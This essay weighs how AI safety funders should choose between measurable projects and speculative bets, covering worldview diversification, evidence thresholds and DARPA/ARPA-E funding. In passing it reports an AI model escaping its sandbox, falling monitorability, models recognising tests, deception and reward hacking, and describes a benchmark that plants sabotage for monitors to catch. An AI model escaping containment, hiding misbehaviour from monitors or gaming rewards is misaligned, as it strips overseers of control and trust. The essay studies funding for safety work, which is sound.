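Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders wait for solutions. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with its chatbot, Grok. Another expected that competition would push leaders to deploy a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety problem.

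Companies promise on paper to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists these commitments in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" danger threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but OpenAI's own leaders decide what is sufficient.

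OpenAI had to apply these promises several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the delays to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI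 was also moving resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then launched the model in phases from September 3 and limited its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. But OpenAI's safety overview acknowledged that Astra's "monitorability", or how well overseers can detect misbehaviour, had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. The company investigated and added more monitoring, but released Astra without waiting for it to become as easy to monitor as Sol. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company paused training again later in September after another incident.

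Known problems delayed OpenAI, but the pause with a stated length lasted only two weeks, and the company released Astra with added safeguards but without solving every problem it knew about. An incident or a threshold set in advance seems to have slowed the company more than a general decline in monitorability did. Competition also limits how long one company will wait. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that they might struggle to agree.

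These are a few decisions by one company, and they fit a narrower version of the argument, which Dai offered in a reply. A funder could replace "legible problems" with problems that are likely to delay a release. By that standard, work on a problem that everyone understands does not speed up deployment if no company would delay a release over it.

One commenter thought this applied to the case that prompted Dai's essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which had made Dai uneasy. The commenter replied that Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model because of flaws in its written description of how its models should behave, so without Carlsmith's help the description would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

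The earlier example shows how sure a funder would need to be that a company will wait. Suppose a company that doesn't wait will release its system in four years whatever happens. Solving the visible problem by then prevents the harm it would have caused and doesn't change the release date. If the company does wait, solving the problem two years sooner raises the chance of releasing with the hidden problem unsolved by 12.5 percentage points. If the two problems are equally harmful and *q* is the probability that the company waits, the gain and the loss are equal when

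12.5 × *q* = 100 × (1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 89%. The faster work does net harm only if the company is more likely than that to wait. If the visible problem is only a tenth as harmful as the hidden one, the figure drops to 44%. Dai's argument is therefore strongest against work on minor problems that would nevertheless hold up a release. The calculation ignores any benefit of having the system two years sooner, which would make the faster work look better.

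### Visible work can uncover hidden problems

The history of RLHF partly supports the claim that safety research speeds up deployment. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company also used RLHF in ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without RLHF, though other researchers dispute this.

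Christiano also has a defence that doesn't depend on ChatGPT. As Dai summarises it, researchers may have to solve visible problems, such as aligning today's models, before less visible ones, such as aligning much more capable systems. Dai questions how strong that dependence is, and asks whether working on even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable.

Experiments can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. OpenAI found its new kinds of failure in July by using the model, and Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model could recognise tests. One of Dai's critics concludes that safety work will be most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the risks and test solutions. When comparing the two kinds of problem, Dai assumed that they were equally easy to make progress on, but progress usually becomes easier as problems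 become more visible.

Visible failures can also change politics. US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved in security incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

But many of the problems on Dai's list would not cause an obvious incident. If an AI system adopted its users' mistaken moral views, those users might think it was behaving perfectly. Experiments are much better at exposing a model that breaks out of its sandbox than one that everybody is wrongly satisfied with.

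### Hidden or just confused?

A problem may also be hard to see because it isn't real. One commenter suggested that legibility might correlate fairly well with importance, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to "fruitless navel-gazing". Another asked how anyone could tell useful work on illegible problems from wasted effort, since these problems are illegible because that is hard to tell.

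Some real problems may be able to wait. If people first build an AI system that lets them correct it, they could settle the philosophical questions afterwards, perhaps with its help. But the commenter who proposed this also warned that someone must decide when and how to correct the system, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

Dai says that some problems on his list have become more legible over the years, which suggests that at least some obscure worries turn out to make sense. To judge how often this happens, a funder would also need to know how many equally obscure worries people examined and then dropped, and nobody seems to have counted them.

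### What a funder would do differently

Dai's argument gives a funder a reason to worry about proposal A, the test for monitors. OpenAI spent part of its August pause extending its monitoring, so a good test might have helped it finish that work sooner. The harm from that would probably be small. If the chance of solving a hidden problem is 10% a year, losing a week lowers it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

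Proposal A could also have the opposite effect. It measures monitors without improving them, and a company that learned its monitor missed 30% of planted sabotage would have a new reason to wait. A funder who accepts Dai's argument could ask the team to include kinds of sabotage that companies haven't considered, and to publish the results even if the monitors do badly.

The case for hard-to-see problems doesn't automatically favor Proposal B, the theory of unintended goals. Its progress would be hard to see, but AI companies already know about the problem it addresses. OpenAI's August statement warned about models that deceive people or find ways to earn rewards without doing what their trainers intended. If B succeeded, companies might deploy powerful systems sooner while the problems on Dai's list remained unsolved. Dai raises the same objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,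 which campaigns against building superhuman AI mainly because of the danger that it would take over. If someone solved that problem, leaders would see no reason to keep holding back.

Such a funder might therefore prefer a third project that explains a hidden problem to the people who decide when to deploy AI. Unlike B, it could have a clear test. Suppose a team receives $300,000 to explain one of Dai's problems to 50 company leaders and officials. If 5 of them could describe the problem accurately beforehand and 25 can do so six months later, the funder knows the project taught them something. This could satisfy Coefficient Giving's preference for legible outputs, though the funder would still need to find out whether any of the 25 acted differently.

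Dai also wants groups to change direction once their problem becomes legible, if other hidden problems remain. A funder could check for this at each grant renewal by asking whether AI companies have begun working on the problem. One commenter objected that legibility usually increases gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help others understand it. Groups that stop at the first sign of outside interest could therefore be stopping too early.

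### What would show the argument wrong

The argument would fail if companies regularly released systems on schedule despite serious problems that their leaders understood. It would also fail if research on visible problems usually exposed the hidden ones before release, or if sceptical specialists who studied Dai's list found that most of the problems rested on confusion or could safely wait.

Funders may soon have better evidence on delays. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. If companies adopt this and publish enough of the documents, funders could see which problems stopped a run, for how long, and whether it resumed because researchers solved the problem or because the company accepted the risk.

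## The case for separate budgets, and whether mixed standards are consistent

A funder who sees merit in both measurable work and high-stakes bets can give each its own budget. One group of staff might spend $50 million on measurable work and ask for a test and a deadline. Another might spend $50 million on high-stakes bets and ask for a good team and a convincing argument. Neither group would have to persuade the other. The danger is that the funder will refuse a good project in one budget while paying for a worse one in the other.

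The best-known defence of separate budgets is *worldview diversification*, the practice of dividing money among several sets of moral and factual assumptions and spending each share on what would be best if those assumptions were right. Karnofsky set out the reasons in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, and Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* gives the funder's current version.

### Reasons to split the money

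Karnofsky's main example compares malaria prevention with campaigns against caging hens. GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar, which Karnofsky treats as roughly equal to one extra year of hen life for each cent spent. The campaigns therefore do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens don't matter morally. More research on cages or malaria would not settle which view is right.

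Coefficient Giving currently divides its work among four worldviews. One prioritises measurable gains in health and income, another preventing global catastrophes, and a third scientific progress, while the fourth includes animal welfare. It thinks these views are often *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no obvious common scale for comparing what they value. It therefore divides money largely by how credible it finds each view, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

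Diminishing returns give a funder a reason to split its money even if a common scale exists. Karnofsky guessed that in a field like AI risk, spending ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal portions of money to divide among ten worldviews, and one portion does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving all ten portions to the best worldview achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while giving one portion to each achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

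Karnofsky also imagines people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets most of the money will share it among everyone's causes, up to the point where returns diminish sharply. By his rough figures, the rich person's own cause would lose half of what it could have achieved, while everyone else's would go from almost nothing to a well-funded programme. Most people would accept those terms if they didn't know whether they would be the rich one.

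The other reasons are practical. A funder that already employs specialists in several fields can move money quickly if its views change. It also learns more about its own judgement from grants like A than from grants like B. If it made 20 grants like A, each with an 80% chance of success, it would expect 16 successes, and getting only 8 would be a clear warning that its estimates were too high. With 20 grants like B, each with a 1% chance, there would be an 82% chance that all of them failed, so the funder would learn little if they did.

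Some donors also split their money as a hedge. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* shows that a donor who dislikes risk, or bets with unknown odds, can have good reason to divide a gift instead of giving it all to the most promising organisation. Suppose A's test would be useful only if AI companies keep relying on monitors, and B's theory only if they stop. A donor with no idea which will happen can fund both, so that one of them has a chance to be useful either way.

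Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to everyone. He thought it made no sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, because such small gifts barely affect the returns to further giving, or for someone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### From whole causes to two proposals

Karnofsky and Coefficient apply these arguments to whole causes, but A and B belong to the same one. Both aim mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a funder could in principle compare them by how much each lowers the chance of one. The argument from incommensurable values therefore gives little support for separate budgets for A and B. The argument is a little stronger if A's test would also catch ordinary sabotage and theft, since some people care much more about those harms than about a speculative catastrophe.

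Disagreement about method carries over better. Karnofsky's worldviews include different beliefs about how to handle uncertainty. One staff member may treat B's 1% chance of success as a rough but usable estimate. A colleague may think nobody can estimate such a number, and that any calculation using it is worthless. The funder can't settle this by calculating how much weight to give the sceptic, because that would require more numbers of the kind the sceptic distrusts. Separate budgets let both act on their views.

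*Worldview Diversification*, from Good Ventures (the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main donors), raises a similar worry about comparing whole causes. It argues that any probabilities assigned to competing worldviews would be "fairly arbitrary", and that modest changes in them could reverse the conclusion.

Diminishing returns also apply within AI safety, but they are a reason to divide the money, not to use two standards. Even a funder with a single standard would stop paying for tests of monitors once another test was worth less than another piece of theoretical work. A funder who uses different standards has to justify them by disagreements about method, or by differences in the evidence each kind of project can provide.

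### What a fixed split can cost

A funder gets the most from its money when the next dollar would do equal good in every budget. This is the *equal marginal value condition*.

Suppose spending *x* million dollars on measurable work produces 100 × ln(*x*) units of good, and spending the same amount on high-stakes bets produces 300 × ln(*x*). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as *x* grows. Increasing spending on either from $10 million to $100 million doubles the good it produces, which matches Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns.

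The marginal value of another million dollars is the slope of each curve. The slope of ln(*x*) is 1/*x*, so the marginal values are 100/*x* for measurable work and 300/*x* for bets. If the funder splits $100 million equally, they are

100 / 50 = 2 and 300 / 50 = 6.

The next million would do three times as much good in the bets budget. To find the best split, let *m* be the amount spent on measurable work and set the marginal values equal:

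100 / *m* = 300 / (100 − *m*).

This gives *m* = 25, so the funder should spend $25 million on measurable work and $75 million on bets. At that split, both marginal values are 4. Compared with the equal split, measurable work loses 100 × ln(2) = 69 units and bets gain 300 × ln(1.5) = 122, for a net gain of about 52 units. A funder who kept the equal split would need about $114 million to do as much good.

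These gains depend on the funder's estimates, and the 300 is much harder to estimate than the 100. If the true figure for bets were also 100, moving money away from the equal split would do harm. The funder could shift a smaller amount instead.

| Measurable work / bets | Change if the figure for bets is 300 | Change if it is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50M / $50M | 0 | 0 |
| $40M / $60M | +32 | −4 |
| $25M / $75M | +52 | −29 |

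Moving only $10 million captures more than half the possible gain and risks very little, because the first dollars moved matter most. The full move to 25/75 does more good than harm if the figure for bets is above about 171. For that figure, the funder should use its best estimate after shrinkage.

### An objection to fixed budgets

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) argues that fixed budgets waste money even if nobody can compare the causes on a common scale. He works at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops ways to estimate things that are hard to measure.

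He starts from what a funder's choices reveal about its values. Suppose that in one year a funder buys 10 units of a "green" good when the same money could have bought 2 units of a "red" good. Elsewhere it buys 3 red units when it could have bought 5 green ones. If it is choosing sensibly, a green unit must be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 red units to it. The next year, the green projects are worse and the red ones are better, but the budgets stay the same. The funder's choices may now imply a value outside that range, although its values haven't changed.

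An example with two AI safety budgets makes the waste easier to see. Each budget is $50 million a year and has its own unit for measuring success, and nobody knows how to compare the two units.

| | Measurable work: units from another $1M | Bets: units from another $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 6 |

If the bets budget lends $1 million to measurable work in year 1 and gets it back in year 2, measurable work first gains 6 units and then loses 2, while the bets budget first loses 2 and then gains 6. Each ends up 4 units ahead by its own standard. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, a change that benefits at least one side and harms neither.

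Sempere considers two remedies. The first is to let the budgets trade with each other, but the exchange rate might then depend on which side negotiates better. He calls such trading schemes "hacks" and suspects that the need for them points to deeper problems with worldview diversification. He prefers the second remedy, in which the funder decides how much it values each kind of good and then equalises marginal values across causes and years.

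### Replies to the objection

Several people who replied to *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* disagreed. One pointed out that the waste comes from fixing each year's spending, and would occur even with a single worldview. In the example, measurable work could spend $51 million in year 1 and $49 million in year 2, while bets spent $49 million and then $51 million. Each budget would gain the same 4 units by moving its own money between years instead of trading. This answers Sempere's example, but it doesn't help a funder whose bets budget has the better opportunities every year, as in the 50/50 split above.

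The same commenter defended barriers between budgets as protection against a worldview that is badly wrong. The people managing an AI-risk budget might become more alarmed each year, keep borrowing from other causes, and never feel safe enough to repay them. The farm-animal budget is separate partly to prevent other people's mistaken alarm from draining it. A funder could limit the danger by making borrowers state in advance what would make them more or less alarmed. B's supporters might agree to repay a loan if, after three years, they still couldn't use their theory to predict which small models would develop unintended goals.

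Other replies denied that a common scale exists, or that a funder needs one. One compared the budgets to voters, since elections settle conflicting preferences without measuring how strongly each person feels. Sempere answered with a world where one koala is the only animal left. An animal budget would spend everything on the koala, even though the same money could do vastly more for people. A commenter replied that this is a problem with budgets for causes, not worldviews, because a worldview that values both animals and people could spend its money on people.

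If a funder divides its AI safety budget into "experiments" and "theory" and runs out of good theory proposals, staff might spend the rest of the theory money on bad ones because it was labelled for theory. If a budget were instead defined by a belief, such as "rough estimates of long shots deserve to be taken seriously", staff could use it to fund an experiment whenever that looked like the better bet.

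Organisations also need steady funding. One commenter imagined a field whose yearly budget swings from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million, and doubted that organisations could survive in it. Sempere agreed, and suggested rebalancing every few years or treating committed money separately from money the funder can still move. For B's team, who need three years of salaries, a funder could guarantee existing grants and rebalance only the money for new ones.

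The most serious difficulty, which Sempere concedes, is that equalising marginal values requires estimates that don't yet exist. He calls the methods for speculative long-term causes "very rudimentary". He thinks large funders should pay for better ones, and guesses that this would cost less than $10 million. In the example with $100 million, a funder who started with an equal split could spend about $12 million on finding the best split and still break even in the first year. But that assumes the research would find the best split. If it only replaced one guess with another, the funder would have $12 million less for grants.

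Sempere's argument is strongest against fixed budgets and weaker against a rough split that staff review every few years. Such a split lets a funder keep some protection against its own errors and still move money when the gap between budgets becomes large.

### One rule, different demands for proof

Even if a funder divides its money well, it still has to decide how much proof to demand from each applicant, which is its *evidence threshold*. Its *decision rule* is how it uses what it knows to approve or reject a grant. A funder can use different thresholds under a single rule, such as "make the grant if the expected good per dollar is above the bar".

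Coefficient Giving describes a rule of this kind, under which a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as promising as one of the same size with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

Drug approval shows how one rule can produce different thresholds. US regulators normally want trials in which a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* calculates which chance would minimise the total expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. For deadly diseases with no existing treatment, such as pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was 27.9%, because rejecting a drug that works does so much harm. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was stricter than 2.5%.

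The cost of gathering evidence matters too. Suppose a funder's bar is $3 of good per dollar, so any $1 million it saves will do $3 million of good elsewhere. A $20,000 pilot of Proposal A would expose half the cases in which the project is going to fail. A has a 20% chance of failure, so the pilot has a 10% chance of saving the $1 million grant. That is worth

0.10 × $3 million = $300,000 of good.

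Spent elsewhere, the $20,000 would have done only $60,000 of good, so the funder should ask for the pilot.

Suppose a $300,000 study of Proposal B would expose one doomed theory in ten and never reject a sound one. B has a 99% chance of failure, so the study has a 9.9% chance of saving the grant money, which is again worth about $300,000 of good. But spending the study's budget elsewhere would do $900,000 of good. The funder should therefore require a pilot from A but no study from B, even though it applies the same rule to both.

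B must still meet the same funding bar, an estimated value above $3 per dollar after shrinkage. B's team can skip an expensive test, but the missing results still count against B.

By Karnofsky's account, Open Philanthropy staff in 2016 would fund "reasonably strong" opportunities in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected, but looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere. Although these requirements differ, they could reflect a single standard if a reasonably strong grant in a promising cause does as much good as a very strong grant in an ordinary one.

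Using two different decision rules is harder to defend. Suppose a funder accepts measurable projects only if their expected return is at least $3 per dollar, but accepts any $1 million bet that would be worth at least $100 million if it succeeded. It would then reject a test of monitors with an expected return of $2.50 per dollar and fund $1 million of theoretical work with a 1% chance of producing $200 million in value, an expected return of only $2 per dollar. By its own estimates, the funder would do more good by reversing the two decisions.

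A funder who dislikes risk could consistently accept a lower average return for a better chance of achieving something, instead of maximizing expected value. But it would have to apply that preference to its whole budget, so it could not be cautious about A while ignoring risk for B.

### Tests a funder can run

A funder can check for inconsistency by sending the same proposals to both budgets. It might pick 20 projects that could fit either, remove any label that identifies a budget, and ask each budget's staff to record an estimated return before deciding. If both groups estimate $4 per dollar but only one accepts, they are applying different standards. If one estimates $2 and the other $6, they disagree about the project, and the funder can find out why. The funder should also send some proposals to two reviewers within the same budget, because reviewers often disagree even when they share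 a standard.

The funder should also watch for applicants who change their descriptions without changing their research. For example, B's team might get money by calling its theory a "benchmark for unintended goals" and adding a small test that nobody needs. The standard would improve the project if it led the team to test the theory's predictions on real models instead. To tell which has happened, a reviewer can compare the old and new research plans with the titles removed.

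A funder can also test its budgets by stating the exchange rate they imply. In the example with $50 million each, the next $1 million produces 2 units in measurable work or 6 in bets. A funder who still won't move any money is acting as if one unit from measurable work were worth three from bets. It may have a good reason, such as suspecting that its staff overestimate bets threefold. Once it writes the reason down, others can challenge it.

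GiveWell points out that anyone who chooses one charity over another is using moral weights, even without thinking about them. Some funders publish theirs. Open Philanthropy valued preventing the loss of one year of healthy life at $50,000, the same as raising 100 people's incomes by 1%. A charity that could save such a year for $50 would therefore return 1,000 times its cost.

An AI safety funder could do this with the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose B's theory would lower that chance by 1 percentage point, and the funder values this at $400 million. If it values A's finished test at $5 million, all of it from reducing the same risk, this implies that the test would lower the chance by 5/400 of a percentage point, or one in 8,000. If staff find that figure absurdly high or low, their two valuations are inconsistent.

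The cost of saving a year of life can differ greatly between government programmes. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared this cost across 587 measures. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. On those figures, moving money from toxin control to medicine could save far more years of life.

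In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objects that this research rests on disputed moral judgements about whose lives are worth saving. She also criticises one of the researchers, John Graham, for misusing the data to claim that federal regulations amount to the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. A lopsided exchange rate is a reason to ask a funder for an explanation, but it doesn't prove the funder is wasting money.

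Funders can also become inconsistent by changing the standard after they see the results. The hiring experiments in *Constructed Criteria* show how easily people do this. Participants chose between male and female applicants for jobs associated with one sex. They rated the applicants' strengths the same regardless of sex, but decided that the job required whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred sex had. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

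A funder that likes B's researchers could similarly decide, after they prove a theorem about a very simple model, that the theorem was the point of the first year, though it would have dismissed the same theorem from a team it liked less. To prevent this, before paying, the funder can write down what would count as a good first year. It may still have to revise that standard if the research takes an unexpected turn, but it should record the reason and apply the revised standard to other teams.

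### Was the 2025 call consistent?

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research marked its favourite topics with stars and set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and moonshots for aligning superhuman AI. According to its guide to those topics, *TAIS RFP* (2025), staff thought that transparent designs and conceptual work had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability", and that moonshots had failed to make clear progress. They warned that they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones in all three areas. This applied even to transparent designs, which would be easy to test once built but which reviewers must judge beforehand.

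These are good reasons for a high bar if staff applied it to their unadjusted estimates. Low tractability means the average project in a field is worth less, and a lack of expertise means estimates have larger errors. Shrinkage accounts for both, so a project in such a field needs a higher unadjusted estimate to be worth the same amount after adjustment.

Suppose that similar projects return $2 per dollar on average and that the bar is $3. In a starred topic, the typical error in an estimate is half as large as the true spread between projects. In a high-bar topic, it is twice as large. By the shrinkage formula, the adjusted values are

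starred topic: (4 × first estimate + 2) / 5

high-bar topic: (first estimate + 8) / 5.

Starred and high-bar projects must meet the same standard of $3 after adjustment, which requires a first estimate of $3.25 for a starred project and $7 for a high-bar project.

If staff adjust an estimate for weak evidence and then compare the result with the high bar, they count the same weakness twice. The high-bar project would need a first estimate of $27 to reach $7 after adjustment. Staff would refuse projects they valued at $6 per dollar while accepting starred projects worth $3.

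Under the rules for moonshots, the funder may have counted doubts about tractability twice. Applicants had to show a record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, and make a strong case that their problem was tractable and that they would have some chance to test ideas against reality. A team that met those conditions had answered the complaint about tractability but still faced the high bar. In the funder's defence, staff who lack expertise may be convinced by an unsound case for tractability.

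However, if staff can't distinguish good proposals from bad ones, raising the bar mostly selects the most persuasive applicants. Outside reviewers could help, but they may disagree with each other. In the comments on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, one researcher regretted that the call put so little emphasis on building AI systems that do what their developers intend, and expected little from the moonshots. Another was more excited by projects resembling the moonshots than by this ordinary alignment work, suspecting that AI companies would adopt ordinary methods anyway if they made models more useful and ignore them if they didn't.

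Proposal B shows a possible problem at the boundary between topics, because its team could apply under the unmarked topic of theory about how training shapes models or present the same work as a new moonshot. Suppose staff gave B a first estimate of $5 per dollar. If they treated the unmarked topic like a starred one, B would pass under that topic and fail as a moonshot, even though its odds of success are the same either way.

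The label could be informative, because the topics had different requirements. Researchers applying under the unmarked topic had to check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their theoretical claims, and staff preferred that they run experiments regularly, starting with simplified models. If B's team accepted those conditions, its proposal would be easier to judge than a moonshot without them, so a lower bar would make sense. But if the team planned the same experiments under either label, treating its proposal differently because of the label would be inconsistent.

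Open Philanthropy also offered moonshot applicants planning grants of three or six months to develop the proposal, consult advisers, find partners and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. This fits a single rule well because, before deciding on a full grant, the funder paid for evidence where it could get it cheaply.

The call was therefore consistent in principle. Its published reasons justify demanding more from the first estimates in the three high-bar topics, even if the funder values success in those topics just as much. The guide gives no figures on how staff treated proposals near the bar, so it doesn't show whether they applied it consistently. Staff could check by comparing the best high-bar proposals they refused with the weakest starred ones they funded, using estimates already adjusted for weak evidence. If the refused proposals have higher estimates, the bar was too high.

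## The case for open entry and strict tests later

A funder can ask for little evidence when a project starts and much more before paying for the next stage. Proposal B, the theory of unintended goals, could then get its first year of funding based on a good argument and lose the rest if the work failed an agreed test. Venture investors do something similar when they pay in stages. Some government research agencies do it without expecting a profit, so they are a closer model for a philanthropy.

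The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US military. Its admirers often cite research it supported in the 1950s and 1960s that led to the internet and the Global Positioning System. Researchers and auditors can also study the records of less famous projects at DARPA and the agencies that copied it.

### Eight questions

DARPA hires scientists and engineers for a few years and lets them choose which proposals to fund. These programme managers can ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it. A manager typically sets a technical target and pays several teams to pursue it in different ways.

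DARPA assesses every proposed programme with eight questions written by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The agency's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them, and the table paraphrases them beside the answers that the teams behind A (the test for monitors) and B could give.

| Question | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Measure how often monitors catch an AI model planting security holes | Predict from a model's training whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it |
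| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Companies run monitors without a shared test of how much they miss | Developers train a model first and then look for bad behaviour, which a model that recognises tests may hide |
| What is new, and why should it work? | 1,000 sessions with known answers; the team needs no new science | A mathematical approach that will probably fail |
| Who would care, and what would change? | Companies that use monitors could fix or replace weak ones | Developers could change a training plan before it produced a dangerous model |
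| What are the risks? | Real sabotage may be subtler than the planted kind | The theory may never work, or may hold only for very simple models |
| What will it cost? | $1 million | $1 million |
| How long will it take? | 18 months | Three years |
| What are the midterm and final "exams"? | A pilot of 50 sessions, then the full test in use at a company | No agreed midterm; for the final, correct predictions about a new model before anyone trains it |

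B's team can answer most of these questions well. It can even describe a test for the finished work, but it has no test for progress along the way, which a funder who pays in stages needs.

### When managers overrule the reviewers

The most detailed evidence on this way of funding comes from ARPA-E, an agency in the US Department of Energy that Congress modelled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. Its programme directors serve three-year terms, design their own programmes and recommend which projects to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Because directors can't make a career at the agency, they have little reason to build a record of safe choices.

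In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for electric-car batteries costing no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. It selected 9 of 74 full proposals. The projects included new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium, so one mistaken assumption was unlikely to make them all fail. Because the target was a price, anyone could tell whether a team had reached it.

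ARPA-E is open to unproven ideas but turns most applicants away. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) counted 10,227 short concept papers. ARPA-E encouraged 19% of the applicants to submit a full proposal and selected 24% of the full proposals it received, for an overall success rate of about 5%. In its calls for proposals, the agency accepts high risk but requires that the work be feasible.

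Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses these scores to compare the directors' choices with the reviewers' rankings. Goldstein and Kearney had scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and results for 165 completed projects, which received $393 million. For a programme that selected nine proposals, for example, they checked whether those were the nine with the highest average scores.

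ARPA-E would have rejected about 55% of the completed projects if it had simply followed the reviewers' ranking. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so they gave the scores some weight. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if they had followed the ranking.

The directors were also more likely to fund a proposal if at least one reviewer rated it highly, while a low score from another reviewer made no measurable difference. So a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 tended to do better than one with three scores of 3. This resembles champion selection, except that the enthusiastic reviewer has no money to award and must persuade the director to fund the proposal.

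To see whether the overruled reviewers were right, Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had produced a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. Three-quarters had produced at least one. Projects that the directors had funded despite a low average score were 4 percentage points more likely to have done so, after adjusting for the size of the award and the type of organisation. But the standard error was 7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points lower to 18 points higher.

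One result supported the critical reviewers. Projects that would have missed the cut if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by their *lowest* score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was one of only two significant differences among 15 comparisons, so it may be due to chance. It could also mean that reviewers who strongly dislike a project have sometimes noticed a real problem.

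Nobody knows how the proposals that reviewers liked and directors refused would have turned out. The results also cover at most six years, while ARPA-E's goal of transforming the energy system will take decades. Kearney has an interest in the agency's success, since he works with an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded. The study is therefore some evidence that letting one person overrule reviewers doesn't greatly reduce early output, but it can't show that the directors found more of the rare large successes.

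Before ARPA-E's directors spend anything on a new programme, they pitch it to their colleagues, who are supposed to attack the idea without attacking the person. Several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a pitch was for nobody to challenge it. An AI safety funder could easily copy this by having a colleague argue against each large grant while leaving the decision to the investigator.

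### Changing projects midway

ARPA-E's directors keep their power over a project after funding it. Teams negotiate *milestones*, results they must reach by set dates, and report on their progress every quarter. A director can then cancel a project, shrink it, or give it more time or money.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors made such changes often, especially to timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The same pattern would appear whether the directors had correctly identified weak projects or the cuts had disrupted research that was going reasonably well.

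Actively managed projects ran longer than planned on average. The 165 completed projects in the later study were planned to last an average of 2.2 years and lasted 2.7. The average award grew 11%, from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. Directors evidently gave many teams more time, so a funder who plans to stop weak projects after a year should also budget for extensions.

Strict milestones may suit some research better than others. According to work by the economist Gustavo Manso, cited by the National Academies, people who are improving a known technology respond well to short-term rewards and firm rules for ending failed projects. People searching for something new need long time horizons and tolerance for early failure, because they will try many things that don't work.

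Proposal B is a search for something new. If its researchers could lose their salaries after 12 months, they might choose theorems they could almost prove already and avoid the harder questions that made the project worth funding. A funder could reduce this danger by treating the theory and the team separately. If the theory failed its test, the funder would stop funding it but give the team six months' salary to propose another.

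### Passing the exam without finding a user

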